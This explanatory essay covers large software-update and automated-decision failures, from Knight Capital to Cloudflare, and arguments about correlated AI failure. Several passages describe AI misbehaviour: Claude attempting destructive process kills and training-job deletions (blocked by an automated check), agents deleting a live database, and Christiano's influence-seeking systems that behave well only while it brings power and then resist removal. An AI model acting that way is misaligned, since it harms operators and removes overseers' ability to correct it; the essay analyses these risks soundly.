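# Could a software update or an automated decision cause a catastrophe? AI systems and the record of large software failures

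## How updates and automated decisions reach millions of systems at once

A software update is any change that a supplier sends to software already in use, such as new code, new settings, or a new version of an AI model. An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving that instance, as when a trading program buys shares or a flight computer pushes an aircraft's nose down. Both are usually routine and useful. A few engineers can repair a fault on millions of machines overnight, and machines can act faster than people could, but a mistake can spread just as widely and take effect just as quickly. Some people argue that such a mistake could do sudden harm on a very large scale, and that the danger grows as AI systems write, approve and act on more of the world's software.

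Much of the evidence comes from six cases between 2012 and November 2026, all accidents as far as anyone has shown. Deliberate attacks matter here only because fear of them makes people rush out updates.

Automatic updating spread gradually. After the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, the analyst Charles Betz told CIO Dive that the practice began with tools that fetched software for Unix and Linux machines. Central patching of company laptops came next, followed by Microsoft's move of its office programs to the cloud. By then, many customers no longer chose when to accept a change.

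### From author to rollback

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, describes how a supplier should release an update. The team plans the change and holds a "pre-mortem", a meeting to imagine how it might fail. They write the update and test it on machines like the customers', and then the supplier's staff use the new version themselves. The next step is a staged rollout, in which a small group of customers receives the update first and the rest get it only if no problem appears. An emergency stop can halt the spread at any point. If something breaks, a rollback returns systems to the version they ran before. CISA warns that automatic rollback is not always possible. For instance, a computer that crashes before it connects to the network cannot download the repair, so someone has to go to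 the machine.

Engineers call the first small group the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains why testing alone will not do: test machines never quite match the real ones, and no set of tests covers every situation. The gain from a canary is simple arithmetic. Suppose a faulty version fails on 20% of requests, and the supplier gives it 5% of the traffic. Then

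overall error rate = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1% of requests instead of 20%, for as long as it takes to notice and roll back.

But a canary reveals only the faults that occur while engineers are monitoring it. Google's engineers point out that performance faults tend to appear under heavy load, so a rollout at a quiet hour may miss them. A latent defect, a fault that does nothing until particular conditions arise, can pass every stage. One caused a failure at Google in June 2025. According to the company's account, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog, engineers had added a feature to a system that checks customers' usage limits and had rolled it out region by region. Nothing failed during the rollout, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later, a policy record with blank fields entered the database, was copied worldwide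 within seconds and triggered the fault.

### Why settings move faster than code

That policy record resembled a configuration update, which changes the data or settings a program reads rather than its code. Suppliers often send these updates faster than new code and with less testing, partly because a setting looks harmless and partly because settings are meant to be changed quickly.

After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, described how it had released new code more cautiously than configuration changes. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new code went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones, and the system automatically reversed the release if it detected trouble. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025,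 engineers rushing to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, changed a security setting, and traffic failed for 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is often useful but rarely necessary.

Meta makes more than 100,000 configuration changes a day, many of them automated. Its paper *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes a safeguard that applies a new setting to one randomly chosen data-centre region, out of more than 20, and watches it for ten minutes. If programs crash or revenue drops, the change goes no further. In one case an engineer set a time limit too short and broke logins across a region, but the check blocked the change before it could spread. Meta counted at least half a dozen such cases. Yet only about 5% of changes went through the regional check at the start of 2024,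 and just over 15% later that year. Meta does not expect ever to reach 100%, because delaying some changes does harm, including security settings and those that shift load between servers to keep up with traffic.

But the gap can shrink. Cloudflare's second *Code Orange* post, from May 2026, reports that most internal configuration changes now spread gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback, and that servers keep using the old file if they cannot read a new one.

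### What a human check adds

Whether a decision counts as automated depends on what the person overseeing it does. Under California's privacy rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading the output fails this test, even if they have the authority to change the result. The rules cover only technology that processes personal information, but the test works well elsewhere.

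Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users of its programming tool approve 97% of the commands it asks permission to run. Most of those are surely harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

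Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing that the automated check would replace the requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so the true figure for engineers guarding their own systems may well be higher. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a human check is most useful when it is infrequent. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of single commands, though many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

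Human checks also take time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Projects accepted changes written by AI agents (AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a task) several times faster than changes written by people. The share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer. In another sample, reported in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for 57.6% of the agent-written changes that received any review. The two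 papers cover different projects and count reviews differently, and people may look at a change without leaving a record.

Handing code review to AI seems to save time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects and found that reviews started by AI agents, or involving several of them, often reached a decision sooner than human-only reviews. It found no matching gain in quality, and most combinations of reviewers that included an AI had more warning signs. But these signs are indirect. For example, one is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes, which will always be true of an AI reviewer that a project runs on every change.

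A changed setting can spread across a network in a few seconds, before anyone could read an alert, understand it and respond. For some failures, people can therefore only check beforehand, and stopping a fast failure usually requires another automated decision. CISA recommends automated monitoring and repair for this reason.

### Common causes and cascades

One fault can cause many failures in two ways. The first is common-cause failure, in which many components fail at once because they share the same fault, supplier or input. Suppose a town has three water pumps, two of them spares, and all three run a control program that cannot handle 29 February. When that date begins at midnight, all three pumps stop, and the spares can't take over because they have the same defect.

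A shop might have four servers, each working at 80% of its capacity. If the power supply in one burns out, its work moves to the other three. Each then faces about 107% of what it can handle, so they fail too, although nothing was wrong with them. This is a cascading failure, which spreads because each failed part puts more load or bad data on the parts still working. A fifth server would prevent this by sharing the load, whereas a fourth pump of the same make would not have helped the town.

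A bad update usually starts as a common cause of failure in the systems that receive it, and it can then set off a cascade among systems that never received it. Bad data can also spread through AI agents. Xing and Lin note in *Looking Forward* (2025) that an error in one agent can pass to every agent that depends on it, and that a small early misreading can compound over a long task without the user noticing.

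### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It concerns two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned and unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, however careful the staff, and he called them "normal accidents". Added safeguards may even create new accidents. Princeton University Press's description of his book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Google's outage of June 2025 also fits the theory closely, because a blank field triggered a dormant fault and the data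 containing that field was copied within seconds.

The main criticism came from researchers who looked for organisations that would be expected to fail but rarely do. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied a Californian power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and found people doing complicated, dangerous work with very few serious errors. Scholars of these "high-reliability organisations" credit habits such as paying close attention to small failures and readily deferring to whoever knows the equipment best.

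Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both camps had misread their examples. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. In their view, engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

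This seems the most useful of the three positions for software. A staged rollout is slack that engineers add on purpose, and sending a setting to every system at once removes it. Perrow is still partly right, since a ten-minute wait reveals only the faults that appear in that time.

### Where AI comes in

AI can play four roles in an accident of this kind, sometimes more than one at a time.

- AI can be the thing being updated. Two updates of 2025 illustrate this, one to the model behind ChatGPT and one to Cloudflare's bot detector.
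- AI can be the author of the update. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for the share of new code at Google that AI generates. Amazon's incidents of 2025 and 2026, which involve AI agents that change live systems, are the case to look at.
- AI can be the reason an update is rushed, without touching the update itself. If AI tools help people find security flaws faster, operators have to patch faster, and the waiting periods are the easiest thing to cut. The outages of November 2026 raise this possibility.
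- AI can be the decider, which acts with nobody approving the step. Amazon's incidents serve here too. Anthropic describes a near miss of its own, in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check blocked it.

The two oldest cases, Knight Capital's trading losses of 2012 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, involve ordinary automation that followed rules people wrote in advance. The CrowdStrike crash does not fit any of the four roles well either, but it is the clearest example of how many systems one configuration file can affect. All three cases are still relevant to AI, because an update that an AI system writes goes out through the same channels as any other.

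Software failures can be compared by how many machines, people or services they reached, how fast they spread relative to the time anyone would have needed to step in, and how reversible the harm was. Engineers call the first measure the blast radius. A failure can rank high on one measure and low on another. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching change that took YouTube down for 13 minutes, which had enormous reach but did almost no lasting damage. A wrong decision by a flight computer affects only the people on board, but rolling back the software can't undo the harm to them.

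## The argument that automated systems could fail together, and the replies to it

Most software failures stay small because the rest of the world keeps working while someone repairs them. The argument that a far worse failure could happen is that this protection weakens as more of the world runs on similar software. The argument has four premises.

1. Services such as power, banking and medicine depend more and more on automated systems, and fewer people remain who could run them by hand.
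2. Many of those systems share AI models, suppliers or data, so a single fault can reach a large number of them at once.
3. Operators repair the small failures they see. Faults that would hit many systems together, but only in unusual conditions, build up unnoticed.
4. A shock, such as a war, a storm or a bad update, then pushes many systems outside the conditions their makers planned for. They fail together, and each failure makes things harder for the rest.

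The conclusion is that society could suffer a failure too large to repair in the usual way, because the people and machines needed for repairs depend on the systems that failed. Each premise is a matter of degree, so people can accept all four and still disagree about how bad the failure would be.

### Christiano's scenario

The main text for this argument is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He wanted to replace the stock image of a single malicious machine that surprises its creators. Half of the essay describes a slow decline in which institutions pursue what they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and lose sight of what they wanted. The other half describes a sudden breakdown.

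In that half, AI systems take over more and more of the work of companies, police forces and armies. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is and prevention is expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail at around the same time.

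Christiano expects the failure to come when society is already weak, such as during a conflict between states or a natural disaster. In his scenario, a few systems malfunction in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face situations increasingly unlike their training data and start to fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. He gives no probability for this scenario and writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

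The essay makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is about dependence and correlation, as in the premises above. The second is that training may produce "influence-seeking" systems, which behave well while good behaviour brings them more power and stop when it no longer does. Much of the argument depends on the second claim, which explains why many systems would change their behaviour at the same moment and why people could not get rid of them afterwards. Christiano calls this last point the key difference between his scenario and a normal accident.

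The cascade could happen without influence-seeking. A program that forecasts demand for electricity may fail in a war because its training data contained no wars. But the conclusion is weaker without influence-seeking, because broken software does not resist repair. An accident would do permanent harm only if people could not keep supplying food, power and medicine long enough to rebuild.

Some of Christiano's readers disagreed about where the boundary lies. A summary of the essay and its discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, labelled the breakdown "failure by enemy action", and a commenter objected that it was really about accidents. The summary's author replied that the accident, if it was one, was building such agents at all. That reply describes Christiano's scenario fairly, but building such agents is a different kind of accident from a faulty configuration file.

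The premise about warnings also changes when the argument no longer assumes that the systems seek influence, because ordinary bugs do not hide on purpose. But engineers mostly find the faults that appear in normal use, so the faults that remain are disproportionately latent, like the one behind Google's outage of June 2025. A fault that many AI agents share can be even harder to spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, a supervisor sees agreement and assumes that all is well.

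This is probably the weakest of the four premises, though. Medium-sized warnings have arrived, from Knight Capital's losses in 2012 to Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025, and some companies have learned from them. Cloudflare responded by rolling out changes to its settings more slowly. It is less clear how much companies learn from each other's failures.

### Competition and careless organisations

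Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described how dependence could grow this far without anyone deciding that it should. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies adopt software that helps managers, and then software that replaces them. The most automated companies close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. Competitive pressure drives this process and continues whichever companies or AI systems take part.

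A critic in the discussion of these stories argued that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could also automate fully, join the same trade and produce just as efficiently, and would have no reason to act against its owners. If that is right, competition alone does not lead to disaster, and the story also requires AI systems with the wrong goals.

The objection counts against the extinction story more than against the first premise. A company that keeps staff who can work without the software, or that waits ten minutes before each change, takes on an expense or a delay that its rivals may avoid. Competition can therefore remove the safeguards that stop accidents from spreading, even if every system does what its owner wants. Critch's scenario is slow, so it helps to explain how dependence builds up but does not explain a sudden collapse.

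Organisations can also cause accidents without any pressure from rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats organisational failure as a danger alongside malicious use and competition. Drawing on that survey, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes operators who give a system broad access because it is convenient, evaluators who test a restricted version that the company later connects to more powerful tools, and managers who receive an accurate warning but put something else first. In each case the model may work exactly as its designers intended, so better models alone would not prevent such accidents.

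### Why more agents do not mean more safety

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) expressed the second premise mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but wrote in a personal capacity. They borrowed the idea from banking, where a bank with a thousand small loans is usually safer than one with a single big loan because borrowers seldom default together. A recession removes much of that safety by hitting all the borrowers at once. In their version, AI agents take the place of the borrowers, and a bad update to the model they all run on takes the place of the recession.

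Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, and each failure costs $1 million. On average, ten agents fail, at a cost of $10 million. That average is the same whether the agents fail separately or together, because expected losses add up regardless of how they are connected, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. But whether the agents fail together does affect how far losses in a bad year can depart from the average.

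Write K for the number of agents and σ² for the variance of one agent's loss, which here is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 with losses in millions of dollars. If the agents fail independently,

variance of total loss = Kσ² = 1,000 × 0.0099 = 9.9.

The standard deviation is the square root of that, or about $3.1 million, so most years cost between $4 million and $16 million. Now suppose that the losses of any two agents have correlation r. Every pair adds to the variance, and there are a great many pairs:

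variance of total loss = Kσ² × [1 + (K − 1)r].

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bracket equal to 100.9 and raises the standard deviation to about $32 million, ten times as much as before. If r is 1, the agents all fail or none do, so on average 99 years out of 100 have no losses and the remaining year has a loss of $1 billion.

Adding agents helps only if they fail independently. The table gives the standard deviation of the total loss as a multiple of the expected loss.

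| Number of agents | Independent | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.16 | 9.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 3.15 | 9.95 |

Nagaraj and Lee prove a sharper version, which concerns the worst periods. They divide each agent's loss into a private part, with average μ, and a shared shock of size M that occurs with probability p. They then ask how much the average agent loses in the worst 5% of periods. As the number of agents grows, and as long as the shock occurs in no more than 5% of periods, the answer approaches

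M × p / 0.05 + μ.

In their illustration, M is 1, p is 0.03 and μ is 0.15. The shock occurs in 3% of periods, so it accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5%, and the average loss in those periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The expected loss over all periods is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Adding agents would reduce the loss in the worst periods towards 0.15 if there were no shock, but with the shock it cannot fall below 0.75.

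One of the paper's applications is a group of agents that write and release code. An update to their shared model worsens every agent's judgement at once, and the harm includes destructive acts such as deleting a live database. With the paper's illustrative numbers for irreversible harm, the loss in the worst periods is about 0.30 if the whole group gets the update, and about 0.025 if a staged rollout stops after reaching 5% of the group.

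The model also covers cascades, in which each failing agent causes, on average, a certain number of further failures. If that number is below one, the outbreak dies out. If it is two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four groups with no links between them limits an outbreak from a single starting point to about 20% of all agents.

Nagaraj and Lee also draw a stronger conclusion, that only prevention can lower the risk of irreversible harm, and that monitoring and review cannot. This follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer cannot stop an irreversible action in time, so it is hardly a separate finding. They also count a compulsory delay or sign-off before the action as prevention. With prevention defined that broadly, their advice is sensible and rather modest. It amounts to removing an agent's permission to delete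 the database, or building in a pause, instead of relying on an alarm that sounds once the data has gone.

All the numbers in their paper are illustrative, as they make clear. They admit that the most important one, the probability of a shared shock, is the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen one such event or none. The mathematics shows how much correlation matters but can't show how much there is. Some evidence that different AI models make the same errors suggests that it is not zero.

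### Gartner's prediction

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), a press release from the business research company, predicts that such a shutdown will happen by 2028. The AI would be part of a "cyber-physical system", a broad term for machinery that computers sense and control, from power grids to drones. Gartner's example is a model that balances supply and demand on a power network. If it were configured wrongly, it might misclassify ordinary demand as instability and cut power to whole regions. The analyst Wam Voster says the cause could be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal".

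The release gives no probability or method for its prediction. It also does not define a shutdown, so it is unclear whether an hour without power in one region would count. Gartner sells advice on the problem, and the release directs clients to a longer report. The release is best read as a statement that some analysts take the danger seriously. Even if the prediction came true, it would show that one misconfigured system could stop one service in one country, not that many systems could fail together.

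Power grids are a common example. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a grid run by many AI systems, in which a mistake blacks out a wide area and brings society to a halt. One of their scenarios has trading agents copying one another in an electricity market. Such scenarios can help identify where failures might occur, but not how likely they are.

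Gartner's remedies are more useful than its forecast. It recommends an override that lets authorised operators take control, a full-scale simulated copy of the system for testing changes, and constant monitoring with a way to roll changes back. The override works only if someone notices the problem and knows how to run the service without the AI.

### Whether people could recover

Most outages end, often within hours, when engineers restore an earlier version of the software. Nagaraj and Lee find that monitoring and quick intervention work well against harm that operators can undo. However, a rollback can't recover data that had no copy, return a payment that has left the bank, or undo the wrong treatment a patient received. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that switching off a dangerous system can prevent further damage without removing what has already spread.

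Recovery also takes longer when many systems fail at once. A technician can visit one crashed computer the same afternoon, but there are too few technicians to reach a million computers that quickly. Correlated failures therefore do more harm than the same number of separate failures, because they use up the help that makes a single failure easy to survive. Most outages are reversible, which rules out a large share of the feared accidents, but this is less reassuring for the most widespread outages.

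Another reply is that people can go back to manual work. Hospitals can write on paper and shops can take cash. How well this works depends on preparation. Sienicki and Sienicki list independent backup systems, staff who keep their old skills, and a practised changeover. Without these, an organisation can feel unable to switch a system off, even when it has every right to, because it has nothing to use instead. Christiano doubted that unaided humans could withstand a large failure unless society made a deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

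Neither side measured this, though it should be the easiest part of the dispute to test. A hospital that turns off its scheduling software for a day will learn much about whether its paper system still works. The first premise is also about a trend, so a drill that went well five years ago is weak evidence of what would happen now.

### Whether different suppliers are enough

Using a variety of suppliers helps. In the example of the 1,000 agents, lowering the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of the total loss from $32 million to about $10 million. But systems can look more independent than they are. Two banks may buy AI models from rival companies that both rent computers from the same cloud provider. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that backups that appear separate can fail together if they use the same communications or information. Dung and Mai, who study layered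 defences against dangerous AI behaviour, likewise argue that how well several protections work together depends on how correlated their failures are.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with no shared model or tools can also fail together if they copy one another more when conditions are bad. In their illustration, an agent passes on 10% of the average behaviour of its peers in calm periods and 60% in stressful ones. The average agent's loss in the worst 5% of periods is then 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17, even though each agent's own problems are independent of the others'. Using different models does not help here, because the agents are linked by how they respond to one another.

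It is an open question whether real agents behave like this. The best evidence that Nagaraj and Lee cite is a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, which repeated a classic test of herding with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. This is encouraging, but models instructed to maximise profit began to copy others when copying was profitable, and those instructions are closer to what a bank would give them. Nobody has tested whether copying increases under stress, as the proof assumes.

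### Disruption is not extinction

The most important reply is that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing it could end humanity, a point Sienicki and Sienicki stress. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Showing that a sudden disaster could lead to any of these requires separate evidence that a failure could have serious effects, that the effects could spread widely, that efforts to stop them could fail, and that efforts to survive or rebuild could then fail as well.

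Their bookkeeping shows how much this matters. The risk of permanent loss by way of a disaster is

P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given the disaster).

Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation-scale disaster had a 5% chance of happening and that humanity had a 99% chance of avoiding permanent loss after it. The risk of permanent loss by this route would be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and a failure that empties the shops in one country may hardly affect a farming village in another. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery from past disasters does not guarantee recovery from future ones. Still, anyone who claims that the damage from an accident would be permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery.

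Christiano's explanation was that influence-seeking systems would remain in place after the crash. In the accident version, the only comparable explanation is extreme dependence on automated systems. The accident version therefore supports concern about a severe disruption lasting a month, or perhaps a year, far better than it supports concern about extinction. It still deserves attention, because a disaster that humanity survived could kill a great many people.

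### AI as a normal technology

Some critics reject the picture of AI behind many of these scenarios. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misaligned AI. They argue that treating AI as a normal technology, rather than as something like a human being, leads to different remedies. Their main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, and they warn that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. In slides of the same title, hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan writes of our readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

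This conflicts with the argument about shared failures less than it seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe the median outcome and did not try to quantify probabilities. A rare shock that hits everyone at once can be a serious danger even if the median outcome is mild. The 1,000 perfectly correlated agents, for example, cause no loss in 99 years out of 100. Power grids and payment networks are also normal technologies, and they can fail across a whole region.

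*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply on LessWrong, mostly addresses other points. It treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that events have already disproved some of the original essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. That would matter here mainly because more capable systems are likely to take over more work sooner, which would make the first premise true earlier.

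Narayanan and Kapoor also answered a critic who believes that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government powers, including limits on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose ways to improve resilience without such powers and discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. For accidents, resilience would include tested backups, staff who can work by hand, and updates that spread slowly enough for someone to stop them. Those measures would also do the most to weaken the four premises, so the two sides could agree on much of what to do, and governments' reluctance to pay is a problem for both, even though they disagree about how bad things might get.

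## Knight Capital, 2012: a partial update and 45 minutes of automatic trading

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroker based in New Jersey, sent millions of unintended orders to US stock markets. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. At the time, it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

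### A missed server and a reused flag

Knight routed its customers' orders with a program called SMARS. It split a "parent" order, such as an instruction to buy 10,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg when set to "yes".

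Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. If activated, Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nobody used the function.

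Knight installed the new code over several days from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. Installing the code in stages gave little protection because the trading programme that used it did not open until 1 August. From that morning, the same flag triggered different code on the eighth server than on the other seven.

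### From warning emails to a failed repair

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave staff almost an hour and a half before the market opened in which they had a chance to find the fault, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

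When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. The 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades, about 19,000 per parent order, in more than 397 million shares of 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

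Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's monitoring tool raised no alarms and did not display the limits, and the tool's figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders within the first second.

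Engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt they rolled back the seven servers that had the new code. This made things worse, because orders carrying the flag were still arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old code had been safe only while nobody sent it such orders. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the faulty trading whatever its cause, but Knight had given the engineers no clear guidance on when to do that.

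### Why the loss is sometimes $440 million and sometimes $460 million

The best figure for the trading loss is about $458 million. Knight Capital (2012) first announced, on 2 August, that it had sold off the unwanted positions at a loss of "approximately $440 million" before tax. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) raised the trading loss to $457.6 million, without giving a reason, and added $3.5 million in professional fees. The total of $461.1 million is close to the SEC's figure of "over $460 million". Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives $468.1 million because it includes further legal and professional costs.

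The loss nearly destroyed the firm. Five days after the accident, investors put in $400 million in exchange for shares they could convert into common stock at less than the market price. In December, Knight agreed to merge with a rival, Getco.

### A formula for errors that nobody stops

Knight could have reduced its risk by making the error less likely or by making it harder for an error to turn into trades. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate these two possibilities in a formula for the expected loss from a decision:

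expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

- P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by approving a loan it should have refused.
- P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. This level runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people lose the power to decide, to override the system or to notice a failure quickly.
- E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when harm occurs.

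They call the framework Bayesian because an operator can revise these probabilities as evidence about incidents comes in. They also prove that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that the system carries out a faulty decision, provided that harm occurs if and only if the system carries it out. An operator can therefore measure this quantity by planting errors and counting how many get through, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

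Their worked example is a lender whose software makes an error in 3% of applications, at an average cost of $50,000 when the error does harm. With almost no human oversight, 85% of the errors go through:

0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application.

Suppose the lender adds human reviewers, who catch 85% of the errors and let 15% through:

0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225.

Suppose instead that the lender adds no reviewers but buys software that makes half as many errors. The expected loss is then 0.015 × 0.85 × $50,000, or about $638. To match the reviewers, the software's error rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.5%. With 1,000 applications a month, the reviewers save $1.05 million and cost $100,000.

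The formula's terms multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected loss, and checks have no general advantage over accuracy. Checking reduces the loss more here because the reviewers are assumed to be very good. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's human testers stopped, the expected loss would be 0.03 × 0.864 × $50,000 = $1,296, slightly more than with the original pipeline. Loan officers may do much better than people clicking through permission requests, but a lender should measure how many errors they catch before relying on them.

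Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight, less successfully. They estimate that Knight could have lost at most $500 million, set the actual loss of $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, and conclude that P(F) was about 98% for each software release. But one loss is not enough to estimate that probability, and a broker whose releases failed 98% of the time would have gone out of business before 2012. Although they argue that companies invest too little in oversight, their hypothetical improvements favour accuracy. Better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, while better oversight cuts it only to $74 million. They leave testing the framework on real incidents to later work. They also concede that heavy automation may have led Knight to test less, in which case P(F) and A are not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

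The formula also fits this case poorly because it describes one decision, while Knight's router made millions of them. A limit that stopped the router after a second would have kept the harm small, though it would not have prevented it. Nagaraj and Lee use a related formula that fits better, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius.

### The flash crash of May 2010

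Knight's accident came from a defect inside one firm. A market can also break down because many firms' programs react to one another, even if each works as its owner intended. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour, briefly wiping out nearly $1 trillion in value. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the SEC's staff wrote with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of futures markets.

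According to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track an index of 500 large US companies, to try to protect itself against a fall in prices. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion. In total, investors who meant to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who meant to add to theirs bought.

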